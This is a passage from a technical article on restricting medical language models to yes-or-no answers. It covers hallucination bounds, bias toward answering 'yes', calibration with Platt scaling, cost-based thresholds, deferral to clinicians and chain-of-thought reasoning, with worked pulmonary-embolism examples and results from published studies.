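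Below the threshold, the judge's mistakes are the valid responses it rejects. If a share b of the training responses falls there, these mistakes contribute b/2 to J, because valid responses make up half the test. The model's own responses fall below the threshold about as often, with a share of at least b − δ. Some of these are valid, but a prompt has at most k valid responses, each with a probability of at most 1/K here, so they account for at most k/K. The rest, at least b − δ − k/K, are errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

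Take a question about a person's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model gets 10% of the judging test wrong and δ is 0.01, then:

E ≥ 2 × 0.10 − 2/364 − 0.01 ≈ 0.185

The model will generate a wrong date at least 18.5% of the time. Birthdays are hard because they follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The titles and page numbers of journal articles are similar facts. When the researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral thesis, all three gave a wrong title and a wrong year.

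#### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors. Real text contains errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect these to raise error rates. The theorem also covers only base models. Hospitals would normally use models with further training, which can change the probabilities and make δ large. Some systems can avoid errors entirely, such as a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

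Whether a response counts as a hallucination also depends on how "valid" is defined. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 framework judged truth only by the training documents. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework if and only if it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. A true sentence about the woman's swollen calf would then be a hallucination. Under the 2025 theorem, the user decides which responses are valid, which avoids this problem.

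For a yes-or-no question, the theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 0, which adds nothing because no error rate can be negative. There is one right answer and one wrong one, so k and K are both 1, and so is the threshold. No answer can have a probability above 1, so the judge rejects every answer and gets exactly the valid half of the test wrong. J is therefore 0.5 for any model, δ is 0, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.

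Kalai and colleagues' second theorem covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer. With C choices, the model's error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest judging error that any model of the same type could achieve with any threshold. For two choices the factor is 1, so if the lowest judging error is 10%, the model will answer at least 10% of the questions wrongly. This is expected because judging whether "yes" is correct is almost the same task as answering.

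Even the second theorem does not bound the error rate for "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?", because it assumes that the prompt determines the right answer. Two of the thousand patients could have identical records although only one has a clot, and Kalai and colleagues explicitly exclude errors that depend on facts outside the prompt. The theorem fits "Does the record mention a swollen calf?" better, because the record contains the answer. Both theorems also assume that the software draws answers at random, whereas a diagnostic program would normally choose the more probable answer. The only way to learn how often the program is wrong about clots is to compare its answers with scans.

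The first theorem helps explain why free text is risky. A question with hundreds of plausible wrong responses gives the model many ways to err, and limiting the answer to yes or no removes nearly all of them. But the model can still choose the wrong answer, and the restriction can make some of those errors more likely.

### Leaning towards "yes"

If a doctor asks "What is wrong with this woman?", the model may fail to mention pulmonary embolism. A yes-or-no question prevents this omission by naming the disease, but a model that tends to agree with whatever a question suggests will answer "yes" too often.

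When a disease is rare, a slight bias toward answering "yes" can make a model's positive answers much less reliable. Suppose the bias raises sensitivity from 90% to 95% and lowers specificity from 90% to 80%. On a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, accuracy drops only from 90% to 87.5%. But among the 1,000 patients, 20 of whom have clots, the model finds 19 clots instead of 18 while its false alarms double from 98 to 196, so its positive predictive value falls from 15.5% to 8.8%.

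#### Paired questions

A test that asks only about findings that are present cannot detect a bias toward answering "yes", since a program that always answers "yes" would get full marks. One solution is to ask two questions about each patient, one about a finding that is present and one about a finding that is absent, and to give credit only if both answers are right. A program that always gives the same answer would then get no credit, even though half of its answers are right.

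Yan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Worse than Random?*, applied this idea to vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They took 118 questions with the answer "yes" from an existing set about medical images and, for each one, wrote a counterpart with the answer "no". LLaVA-Med-v1, a medical model, answered 43.2% of the individual questions correctly but got both questions right in only 3.4% of the pairs. GPT-4o answered 69.9% of the individual questions correctly and got both right in 55.1% of the pairs.

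These two figures give the share of pairs in which a model got exactly one question right. If a is its accuracy on single questions and b its accuracy on pairs, the share is 2(a − b), or 80% for LLaVA-Med-v1 and 30% for GPT-4o. Apart from any refusals, the model gave the same answer to both questions in these pairs. LLaVA-Med-v1's answers therefore usually did not depend on whether the finding in the question was present.

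Yan and colleagues then built a much larger set, ProbMed, with 57,132 questions about 6,303 images. A model got credit for a category only if it correctly answered every question in that category about an image. In the diseases and findings category, GPT-4o scored 29.3%, GPT-4V 35.2% and Gemini Pro 27.9%. Random guessing would have scored 35.7% under the same rule.

The models made errors in both directions. In 60% of its errors on diseases and findings, Gemini Pro accepted something absent, and in 39% it denied something present. For GPT-4V, the figures were 42% and 52%. All of these models are now old, and the set is more useful as a design for a test than as a measure of what models can do.

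#### Newer tests on chest X-rays

*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 1,852 asked whether a particular finding was present, and the right answer was "yes" for about 60% of them.

Two of the systems leaned heavily in opposite directions. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to all 2,513 questions it answered. Mistral-Small-4-119B, a much larger general-purpose model, answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about findings. A developer therefore can't assume that a model leans towards "yes" and has to measure the direction for each one.

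The proportion of questions whose correct answer was "yes" strongly affected the scores. In one group of 452 questions, a radiologist had marked the finding on the X-ray, so the correct answer was always "yes". MedGemma-27B-text, which received the question but no image, scored 91.8% on this group because it answered "yes" to nearly everything. It beat Gemma-4-26B, which also received the X-rays, by 4.5 percentage points. In another group, the correct answer was "yes" for 650 questions and "no" for 750. MedGemma-27B-text scored 46.4% on that group, less than the 53.6% that a program would get by always answering "no".

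Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether the image affected the answers by keeping each question and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. When the swap reversed the right answer, the three vision-language models that made real use of the image changed between 48% and 54% of the answers they had originally got right, and the answers they left unchanged were now wrong. When the right answer stayed the same, they still changed 22% to 26% of their correct answers.

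This method reveals more than a count of "yes" answers because a model could answer "yes" as often as it should and still give that answer for the wrong patients. A hospital could run a similar test on written records by asking the model the same question about a patient with a clot and a similar patient without one.

The researchers also gave a balanced set of 200 cases to two radiologists, who scored 86% and 82%. The systems scored between 50% and 73%.

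#### Why naming the disease might matter

The cause of the lean towards "yes" is not well understood. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) reports that the lean appears in many kinds of yes-or-no tasks, and that earlier researchers had offered little explanation beyond tentatively pointing to unbalanced training data.

An experiment on X-rays gives some evidence that naming the disease in the prompt makes diagnosis worse. In *Test-Time-Scaling for Zero-Shot Diagnosis with Visual-Language Reasoning*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2025) split diagnosis into two steps. A vision-language model with 11 billion weights first described the image, and a language model then chose between "normal" and "pneumonia" from the description alone. The researchers prompted the first model either for any visual features or only for features associated with pneumonia.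 The neutral prompt gave a higher AUROC, and they suggest that naming the disease led the model to invent signs of it and to overdiagnose.

That explanation is plausible, but AUROC does not measure overdiagnosis directly. If naming pneumonia had raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUROC would not have changed, and a higher threshold could have corrected the excess of "yes" answers. A lower AUROC means the model became worse at separating sick patients from healthy ones, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

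The experiment also shows that restricting a system's final answer does not rule out fabrication. The second step in Byun and colleagues' system returns only one of two labels, but it works from a written description that may contain invented findings, and a user who sees only the label would not know about them. The restriction prevents fabrication throughout a system only if no earlier step writes free text.

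All of these tests used images. They show that the lean exists and can be large, but not how strongly a model would lean when reading a written record like that of the woman with the swollen calf.

### When none of the permitted answers is right

A closed answer set can also leave out the right answer, as Ahmed's list of 24 diseases left out pulmonary embolism. Adding a "none of these" option can address this, but models often fail to choose it.

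Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this with a sample of 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions. They replaced the correct option in each question, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers". A clinician then reviewed the changed questions and kept the 68 in which the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of these questions, with instructions to reason step by step.

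All six models did worse on the changed questions. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, fell from 92.6% to 83.8%. OpenAI's o3-mini, another reasoning model, fell from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns of answers, since both versions require the same medical reasoning. Another possible explanation is that a model only has to recognize the right option in the original version, but has to reject all the others in the changed one. A model may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct in exams. The study did not include questions in which that option was present but wrong, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. With only 68 questions, the exact size of each drop is also uncertain.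 Whatever the cause, a diagnostic system may well name another disease when the patient's disease is missing from the list.

Newer models do better but still miss many such cases. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) tested two OpenAI models on MetaMedQA, a set of 1,373 medical questions. Some questions don't include the right answer among the options, and others cannot be answered at all. Earlier researchers had used the set to argue that language models lack the awareness of their own knowledge that medical reasoning requires.

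| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Missing answers recognized | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognized | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |

The stronger model recognized more than three times as many missing answers, so the failure is not a fixed limit of language models. But it still missed about a third of the missing answers and more than two fifths of the unanswerable questions. Its average confidence was high even when it was wrong, so a high probability is weak evidence that the list includes the right disease.

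Test scoring may be part of the reason. Kalai and colleagues note that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, guessing never scores worse than admitting doubt. Of the ten influential language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers who train models to do well on such tests encourage them to guess.

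#### A yes-or-no question with too little information

The record may contain too little information to tell whether the woman has a clot, and in that case neither "yes" nor "no" is justified, even though one of them is correct.

Lotfinia and colleagues replaced every chest X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings, nearly always writing "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest". Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B answered "no" whenever they answered, while LLaVA-Med-7B kept answering "yes".

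Gemma's reply was the best one available, and a strict yes-or-no restriction would have replaced it with an unsupported "yes" or "no".

A "no" of this kind is dangerous because it looks like any other "no". In the table, 2 of the 884 patients with a "no" have a clot, or about 0.2%. Suppose the notes of some other patients failed to reach the model and it answers "no" for all of them. If the missing notes are unrelated to who is ill, 2% of these patients have a clot, the same as before anyone asked the model and about nine times the rate among the other patients with a "no". Unless the system can defer such cases to a clinician, the doctor on duty sees the same "no" for both groups.

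## Setting a threshold and letting the system decline to answer

The score of 0.67 for the woman with the swollen calf means only that the model gave "yes" twice the probability of "no" as its next word. It would mean a 67% chance of a clot only if about 67 of every 100 patients with that score had one, and nothing in the calculation compares scores with diagnoses.

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often the disease occurs. A quick check is to average the scores, which should come to 0.02 for the thousand patients because 20 of them have a clot.

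Raw scores can fail this check badly. *MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that returns probabilities without writing text, built on the same Qwen3.5-9B as Clef-Flash. The model predicted, 24 hours after a patient's admission, whether the patient would die in hospital, using their records from the previous year up to that moment. Its average score was 0.312, although only 2.6% of the patients died. It ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but overstated their risk twelvefold on average.

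The usual measure of this fault is the expected calibration error (ECE). The software sorts patients into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of patients who had the outcome:

ECE = Σ (patients in bin / all patients) × |average score in bin − share with the outcome in bin|

The model's ECE was 0.286, which can equal 0.312 minus 0.026 only if the scores were too high in practically every bin.

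### Asking the model for a percentage

A developer could also ask the model to state a probability. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024) compared these stated probabilities with token probabilities in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*. They gave six large open models two-option questions drawn from four medical exam datasets and the notes of 200 patients. Each model wrote its choice and the probability that the choice was right, and the researchers also recorded the probability the model assigned to the token "A" or "B".

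The token probabilities had a higher AUROC than the stated probabilities in 29 of 30 comparisons. With Gemma-2-27B on questions about clinical knowledge, the AUROC was 0.959 for token probabilities and 0.916 for stated ones. The models usually stated multiples of ten, which left many questions tied, and sometimes gave their own answer a probability below 50%. But both kinds of probability tended to be near 0 or 1 even when the answer was wrong.

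A patient's record, unlike most exam questions, may not contain the information needed for an answer. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) turned the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients into text and asked two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-70B, about sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure. Physicians had reviewed the charts and found these conditions in 43%, 16% and 11% of the patients, respectively.

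The token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.499 and the stated percentages 0.509, so both were about as good as guessing. The token probabilities for "yes" fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient. For Mistral, this gave an ECE of 0.07 on sepsis and 0.21 on heart failure. The sepsis figure is low only because a near-constant score of 0.33 is closer to 43% than to 11%. A low calibration error therefore means little without a measure of how well the scores separate sick patients from healthy ones.

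As a third method, Gao and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict the diagnosis from the models' last hidden states. This did much better, and on sepsis it nearly matched XGBoost trained directly on the patients' measurements. The hidden states evidently contained information about the patients that the scores for "yes" and "no" did not, which favors using a trained classification head. Both language models are old, though, and Lee and colleagues' result on deaths shows that a newer model's token scores can rank patients well.

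Newer models that read medical images are still overconfident. Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion weights. They asked each question 20 times and took the share of matching answers as the model's confidence. All eight models were more confident than accurate. Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 95.4% and was right 65.1% of the time. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was right 56.2% of the time, and its confidence was also about 30 percentage points too high. The gap was smaller for questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, than for open-ended ones.

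### Recalibrating the scores on local cases

A hospital can correct the scores if it has some patients whose diagnosis it knows. A common method is Platt scaling:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × s + b))]

Here s is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", and p is the corrected probability. Software fits a and b by minimising the loss on the local cases, the same loss used to train a classification head. Changing b raises or lowers every patient's probability, while changing a spreads the scores out or draws them together.

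Suppose the fit for pulmonary embolism gives a = 1 and b = −2.5. The correction then multiplies each patient's odds by exp(−2.5), or 0.082. The woman's score of 0.67 corresponds to odds of 2 to 1, which become 0.164 to 1, a probability of 0.14.

*DIASENTINEL* (Shueh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of correction to a system that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within a year. The system's raw scores, from a softmax over two tokens, averaged 21.3%, while 6.0% of patients developed diabetes. The fitted values were a = 1.0049 and b = −1.5693. Since a is almost exactly 1, the correction essentially divided every patient's odds by 4.8, which lowered the average to 6.0%. The corrected scores were also close to the observed rates within groups. In the group that the system labelled high-risk, the average prediction was 11.5% and 11.7% of patients developed diabetes.

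Platt scaling needs few labelled cases, but more than the headline figures suggest. In Lee and colleagues' study, using 50 labelled patients cut the ECE for deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. But 50 patients would include only one or two deaths, and a program that gave everyone a risk of zero would have had an ECE of 0.026. With all the labelled cases, the ECE fell to 0.007.

The hospital also has to test the correction on patients whose data wasn't used to fit it. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing appendicitis in children, fitted and tested a correction on the same patients, so it calls the improvement only "apparent". Corrections also don't always work on other kinds of questions. When Lee and colleagues applied one fitted on exam questions to published case reports, the ECE rose from 0.071 to 0.112.

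Platt scaling cannot improve a poor ranking because it keeps patients in the same order as long as a is positive. On questions with fixed answers, it cut the ECE of the stated confidence in Byun and colleagues' mid-sized models from 0.243 to 0.038 but left the AUROC unchanged.

Another option is to train the model to score the permitted answers directly. In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained one version of a medical image model to do this and another to write its answers as text, using the same images for both. On yes-or-no questions about findings in chest X-rays, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.01 for the scoring version and 0.30 for the text version, though the two were about equally accurate. Tang and Chen caution that the scoring version also received more detailed training labels, so the change of output may not explain the whole difference. The scoring version's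 average sensitivity was only 56%, so even very well calibrated scores can come with many missed findings.

#### When prevalence changes

The fitted b depends on how common the disease was among the local cases. Suppose the hospital fitted it when 2% of patients had clots, and the share later drops to 1% because family doctors start referring milder cases. If patients with and without clots still get the same kinds of scores as before, every patient's odds should change in proportion to the odds of disease in the whole group:

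new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds)

The prevalence odds fall from 1:49 to 1:99, so the woman's odds fall from 0.164 to 0.081 and her probability from 0.14 to 0.075. Her record and raw score have not changed, but the old correction would now overstate her risk by nearly a factor of two. In a group where 20% have clots, her probability would be 0.67, and the uncorrected score would be right by coincidence.

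A hospital that knows its new prevalence can adjust b by the logarithm of the ratio in brackets. But if its patients have changed in other ways, such as having smaller clots that cause fewer symptoms, the hospital has to refit the correction on new cases.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

The next step is to decide what probability justifies a "yes". If the model answers "no" to a patient with probability p of a clot, the expected cost is p times the cost of a missed case. If it answers "yes", the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. "Yes" is the better answer when:

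p × cost of a missed case > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Solving for p gives the threshold:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

If a missed clot is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for answering "yes" is a probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. At the woman's probability of 0.14, the expected harm of answering "no" is 0.14 × 9, or about 1.3 false alarms, compared with 0.86 for "yes", so the answer should be "yes". At 0.075, after the fall in prevalence, the expected harm is 0.68 for "no" and 0.92 for "yes", so the answer should be "no".

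The same costs explain why a program that always answers "no" is a bad choice despite its accuracy of 98%. It misses 20 clots, which cost as much as 180 false alarms. The model in the table of 1,000 patients is less accurate, but its 98 false alarms and 2 missed clots cost only 116. (Net benefit, a measure for comparing diagnostic systems, uses the same ratio of costs.)

The threshold of 0.10 applies to corrected probabilities. With the correction above, it corresponds to a raw score of about 0.58. If the hospital applied 0.10 to the raw scores, the model would answer "yes" to anyone whose real risk was above 0.9%, which is below the average patient's risk of 2%.

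Doctors have to supply the nine-to-one ratio, because it depends on what follows a "yes". Gu and colleagues note that low thresholds suit low-risk interventions and high thresholds suit invasive procedures. If "yes" leads to a scan, a false alarm exposes the patient to some radiation and uses an hour of scanner time. If it leads straight to blood thinners, a false alarm can cause bleeding, so the threshold should be higher.

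Developers often set a threshold without stating how harmful they consider each kind of error, but every threshold implies a ratio between the two harms. A threshold of 0.5 treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. Shueh and colleagues labelled patients high-risk above 0.056, which implies that missing a future case of diabetes is about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. They chose that value because it maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity. With calibrated scores, this rule always puts the threshold close to the prevalence, so the ratio depends on how rare the disease is rather than on how much harm each error does.

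A lower threshold can also make a model seem better at recognising illness than it is. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a language model predicting a complication of brain haemorrhage gave false reassurance less often than intensive care specialists did. The study attributes this to a more cautious threshold, since the model was also less likely to rate patients as low-risk when they never developed the complication.

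### "Unclear" as a third answer

The simplest way to allow for doubt is to add "unclear" to the permitted answers. This works even if the supplier provides only the model's text output. It also suits obviously incomplete records, as in the experiment where Gemma usually declined to answer when given a photograph of a cat instead of a chest X-ray.

But the developer can't easily control how often the model abstains. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) gave models medical multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Qwen3-14B abstained on 22.2% of them when the prompt contained only the question, and on 1.3% when it also contained solved examples. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, abstained on 40.9% without examples.

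Models also differ in whether they tend to abstain too often or diagnose too early. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of psychiatric diagnosis that reveals each case bit by bit, Gemini-Flash-2.5 and Mistral-3.1-24B seldom diagnosed too early but often abstained even when there was enough evidence. Claude-Opus-4.6 and MedGemma-27B often diagnosed before there was enough. If a hospital replaced one of these models with another, its number of "unclear" answers could change sharply.

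"Unclear" also covers two situations that call for different responses. If the woman's oxygen level is missing from the record, a nurse can measure it, but if the record is complete and still ambiguous, a doctor has to judge. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore tests models with separate options for requesting more information and for handing the case to a clinician.

An ordinary program can detect some missing information without the model. Shueh and colleagues' system counts how many of four key measurements a patient has and shows that number beside the risk score.

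### Deferring the middle band

The alternative is to let the model answer only yes or no, but defer the case to a clinician if the probability falls in a middle band. This requires calibrated scores, but it lets the hospital directly control how many cases go to clinicians.

The band for deferring also depends on how the hospital weighs reviews against errors. Suppose a doctor's review is 0.45 times as bad as a false alarm and always reaches the right diagnosis. Deferring is then better than answering "no" when 9p is above 0.45, so when p is above 0.05. It is better than answering "yes" when 1 − p is above 0.45, so when p is below 0.55. The hospital should send patients with p between 0.05 and 0.55 to a doctor, including the woman at 0.14.

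This band lies around 0.10, where the decision is hardest given the harm assigned to each type of error, rather than around 0.5, where the diagnosis is most uncertain. A patient with a 0.60 probability of a clot may well not have one, but clearly needs a scan.

*Coverage* is the share of cases the model answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are right. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines them this way and adds a third measure, the reduction in errors compared with answering every case. The table below sorts the thousand patients by corrected probability. Without deferral, the model answers "yes" above 0.10 and makes the same 100 errors as before.

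| Probability of a clot | Patients | Clots | Errors without deferral | Errors with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 870 | 1 | 1 missed | 1 missed |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 1 missed | Deferred |
| 0.10 to 0.55 | 111 | 15 | 96 false alarms | Deferred |
| Above 0.55 | 5 | 3 | 2 false alarms | 2 false alarms |

With deferral, the model answers 875 patients, a coverage of 87.5%. It gets 872 of them right, so its selective accuracy is 99.7%, up from 90% when it answered everyone. The 125 reviews cost 56 and the three remaining errors cost 11, for a total of about 67, compared with 116 without deferral.

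The 99.7% figure makes the model look better than it is, because nearly all of its answers are an easy "no". Sixteen of the 20 clots are now among the deferred patients, and doctors have to find them.

### The guided deferral system

A deferred case normally reaches the doctor with no help from the model. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, built a system that defers uncertain cases and sends some guidance with them. Its main task was to read spinal MRI reports and decide whether each of three kinds of narrowing was present at each of six levels of the lower spine. A hundred reports gave 1,800 yes-or-no questions, and about 95% of the answers were "no".

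The system used Tulu V2, an open model with 13 billion weights. Strong and colleagues had a version with 70 billion weights write sample answers, discarded those that contradicted the experts' labels, and trained the smaller model on the rest. For each question, the trained model writes a probability that the narrowing is present, the best reason to think it is, and the best reason to think it isn't.

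A second probability comes from the model's hidden states. The software averages the final-layer vectors over all the tokens of the written answer, and a small neural network, trained on labelled cases, converts the average into a probability. The combined prediction is the mean of the two:

combined = 0.5 × hidden-state probability + 0.5 × stated probability

The system then measures confidence as the distance from 0.5:

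confidence = 2 × |probability − 0.5|

If the stated probability is 0.60 and the hidden-state probability is 0.20, the combined prediction is 0.40 and its confidence is 0.20. The system defers every case whose confidence is below a threshold the hospital chooses.

On 540 test questions, the trained model had these results:

| Prediction | F1 score | ECE | Accuracy averaged over all deferral rates |
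|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.988 |
| Hidden-state | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.997 |
| Combined | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.997 |

The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The combined prediction had the highest F1 score, but it was poorly calibrated because it averaged in the poorly calibrated stated probability. The hidden-state prediction was almost as accurate and far better calibrated, which fits with Gao and colleagues' finding about hidden states. In the last column, a program that ignored the reports and always answered "no" would score about 0.95. The small model's stated probabilities did worse than this before training, scoring only 0.897.

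Strong and colleagues also point out that ECE is not very informative when most answers are "no", because the bin with the lowest scores holds nearly all the cases. Their alternative splits 30% of the weight equally among the bins, regardless of how many cases each contains. The hidden-state prediction has an error of 0.08 by this measure, compared with 0.01 by ECE.

They then tested the guidance on 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them a spinal specialist. Each answered the 30 questions on which the system was least certain. Participants who disagreed with the model saw its guidance and could change their answers. All 20 became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. They were also more likely to change their answers when the model was right than when it was wrong.

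This is encouraging, but the trial had no group that was told only that the model disagreed. Learning of the disagreement may have been enough to make people reread the report, so the benefit of the written reasons is unknown. Participants also received no guidance when they made the same mistake as the model. And because the guidance is free text, it can contain fabricated claims.

For pulmonary embolism, the deferral rule would have to change. It treats a probability of 0.10 as fairly certain, with a confidence of 0.80, even though "yes" and "no" are equally good choices at that probability. A hospital with a threshold of 0.10 should measure distance from that value instead.

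### Too many deferrals and confident errors

A system can reach almost any selective accuracy by deferring more cases, but this shifts work back to the doctors the system was meant to help. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* warns that a system that abstains too readily can also delay care, which may be dangerous for a patient with an untreated clot.

Deferral can also change how doctors decide. Researchers often estimate its benefits by assuming that a doctor who receives a deferred case decides as if there were no AI. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians. The clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, first without AI and then with AI predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic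 lung disease. For about half of the clinicians, the system withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician.

Clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, but only 50% of the time when they saw wrong AI predictions. Withholding those predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left more patients who needed treatment untreated than they had without AI. The effect was strongest among those who had not used AI at work before. Some may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although all of them had ticked a box confirming that they understood it did not mean this.

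Jabbour and colleagues also tested deferral under favorable conditions. They used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

In the example with 125 deferred patients, errors of this kind could cancel the benefit of deferral. That benefit was equivalent to avoiding about 49 false alarms, assuming doctors found all 16 clots. If they missed six, and each missed clot counts as much as nine false alarms, the added harm would equal 54 false alarms, and the hospital would have done better to let the model answer every case.

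The system can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a wrong answer with such high confidence that the case never reaches a doctor. This happened with the one clot among the 870 patients below 0.05. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of older models, found that 88.4% of the most serious errors came with high stated confidence. The rate ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok.

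Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't move these cases into the middle band without also moving many correct answers there. A second source of information can change that order. On questions with fixed answers, Byun and colleagues found that the confidence of three mid-sized models separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.66. They then combined confidence with other signals. Using the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, instead of a measure of whether the answer depended on the image, raised the AUROC by 0.15 for one model and 0.06 for another.

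Some confident errors will remain whichever signal the system uses. To estimate how many, the hospital has to follow up a random sample of the patients who got a confident "no". Otherwise, it would learn of a missed clot only if the patient came back.

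## Whether the model should reason before it answers

A developer who wants a yes-or-no answer about the woman with the swollen calf still has to decide whether the model may write anything else, and whether that text comes before or after the answer. The model can *answer at once*, with "yes" or "no" as its first token. It can *reason first*, writing a chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning) before its restricted answer. Or it can answer first and *explain afterwards*.

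The order of the reasoning and the answer matters because a model predicts each token from the text before it. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore change it, for better or worse. An explanation written afterward can't, although asking for one might, because the request is part of the prompt.

A model can reason first and still be restricted to a yes-or-no answer. The software lets the model write freely until it writes a phrase such as "Final answer:", then permits only "yes" or "no". The hospital can keep or discard the reasoning.

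### How written steps help and harm

A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model that answers immediately has to get from the patient's record to the diagnosis in one pass through those layers. Writing 200 tokens of reasoning first gives it another 200 passes, each of which can use the tokens already written.

Reasoning before answering can help a model apply the Wells score, a checklist that doctors use for pulmonary embolism. Among other items, the score gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 1.5 points for a pulse above 100. A patient with both has at least 4.5 points, and a total above 4 puts the patient in the "likely" group. A model that answers at once has to find both items, add their points and compare the sum with 4 without writing anything down, while a model that reasons first can write "3 + 1.5 = 4.5"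 and then use the total.

The same process can carry a mistake into the answer. Suppose another patient has a pulse of 110 and normal legs, which gives 1.5 points, but the model writes that one calf is swollen. The total becomes 4.5, and the model can then reach "yes" even if every later step is correct. Unlike the angiogram in the earlier free-text example, which came after the "Yes", a detail invented in a chain of thought can change the diagnosis, even if the hospital stores only the final word.

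Reasoning first also makes it harder to set a threshold. After a chain of thought that ends "so a clot is likely", the next-token probability of "yes" will usually be close to 1, because "yes" is the only answer that fits the sentence before it. The model's overall probability of answering "yes" is an average over every chain of thought, r, that it might have written:

P(yes | record) = Σ P(r | record) × P(yes | record, r)

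There are too many possible chains of reasoning to list, but the software can draw 20 at random and count how many end in "yes". If 12 do, the estimated probability of a "yes" is 0.60. This method requires 20 long replies for each patient instead of a single run of the network, and the hospital still has to recalibrate the result against known diagnoses.

### Two large studies with opposite results

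In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models with two prompts, one for the final answer only and one for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer. The 87 tasks used health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Some tasks required a diagnosis, while others involved extracting information, answering questions or writing summaries.

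With chain of thought, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) had a lower average score. The strongest models also lost points, but fewer than most. On a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini-2.5-flash fell by 1.6 points from 44.8, DeepSeek-R1 by 2.1 from 44.2, and GPT-4o by 3.5 from 44.2. Thirteen models improved, ten of them by less than one point. Weaker models tended to lose more, with some exceptions. Qwen3-32B, for example, was among the best fifth of the models but lost 6.6 points in its thinking mode. Wu and colleagues also reworded the prompts in four ways for four of the models, and chain of thought lowered the scores each time.

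For each of four models, they then sorted the cases into ten groups by the number of words the model had written when reasoning, and compared the two prompts on the same cases. GPT-4o's loss from reasoning grew from roughly 5% in the groups with the shortest reasoning to 15% in those with the longest. For Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model, it grew from about 5% to 22%. Answer-only scores fell much less across the same groups, so difficult cases do not fully explain the pattern. But a case that confuses a model when it reasons could lead to both a long text and a wrong answer, so these figures don't show that forcing the model to be brief would help.

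The losses were smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the record. Wu and colleagues used software to list the medical concepts in each text and calculated two measures:

overlap = concepts in both texts / concepts in either text

coverage = concepts in both texts / concepts in the record

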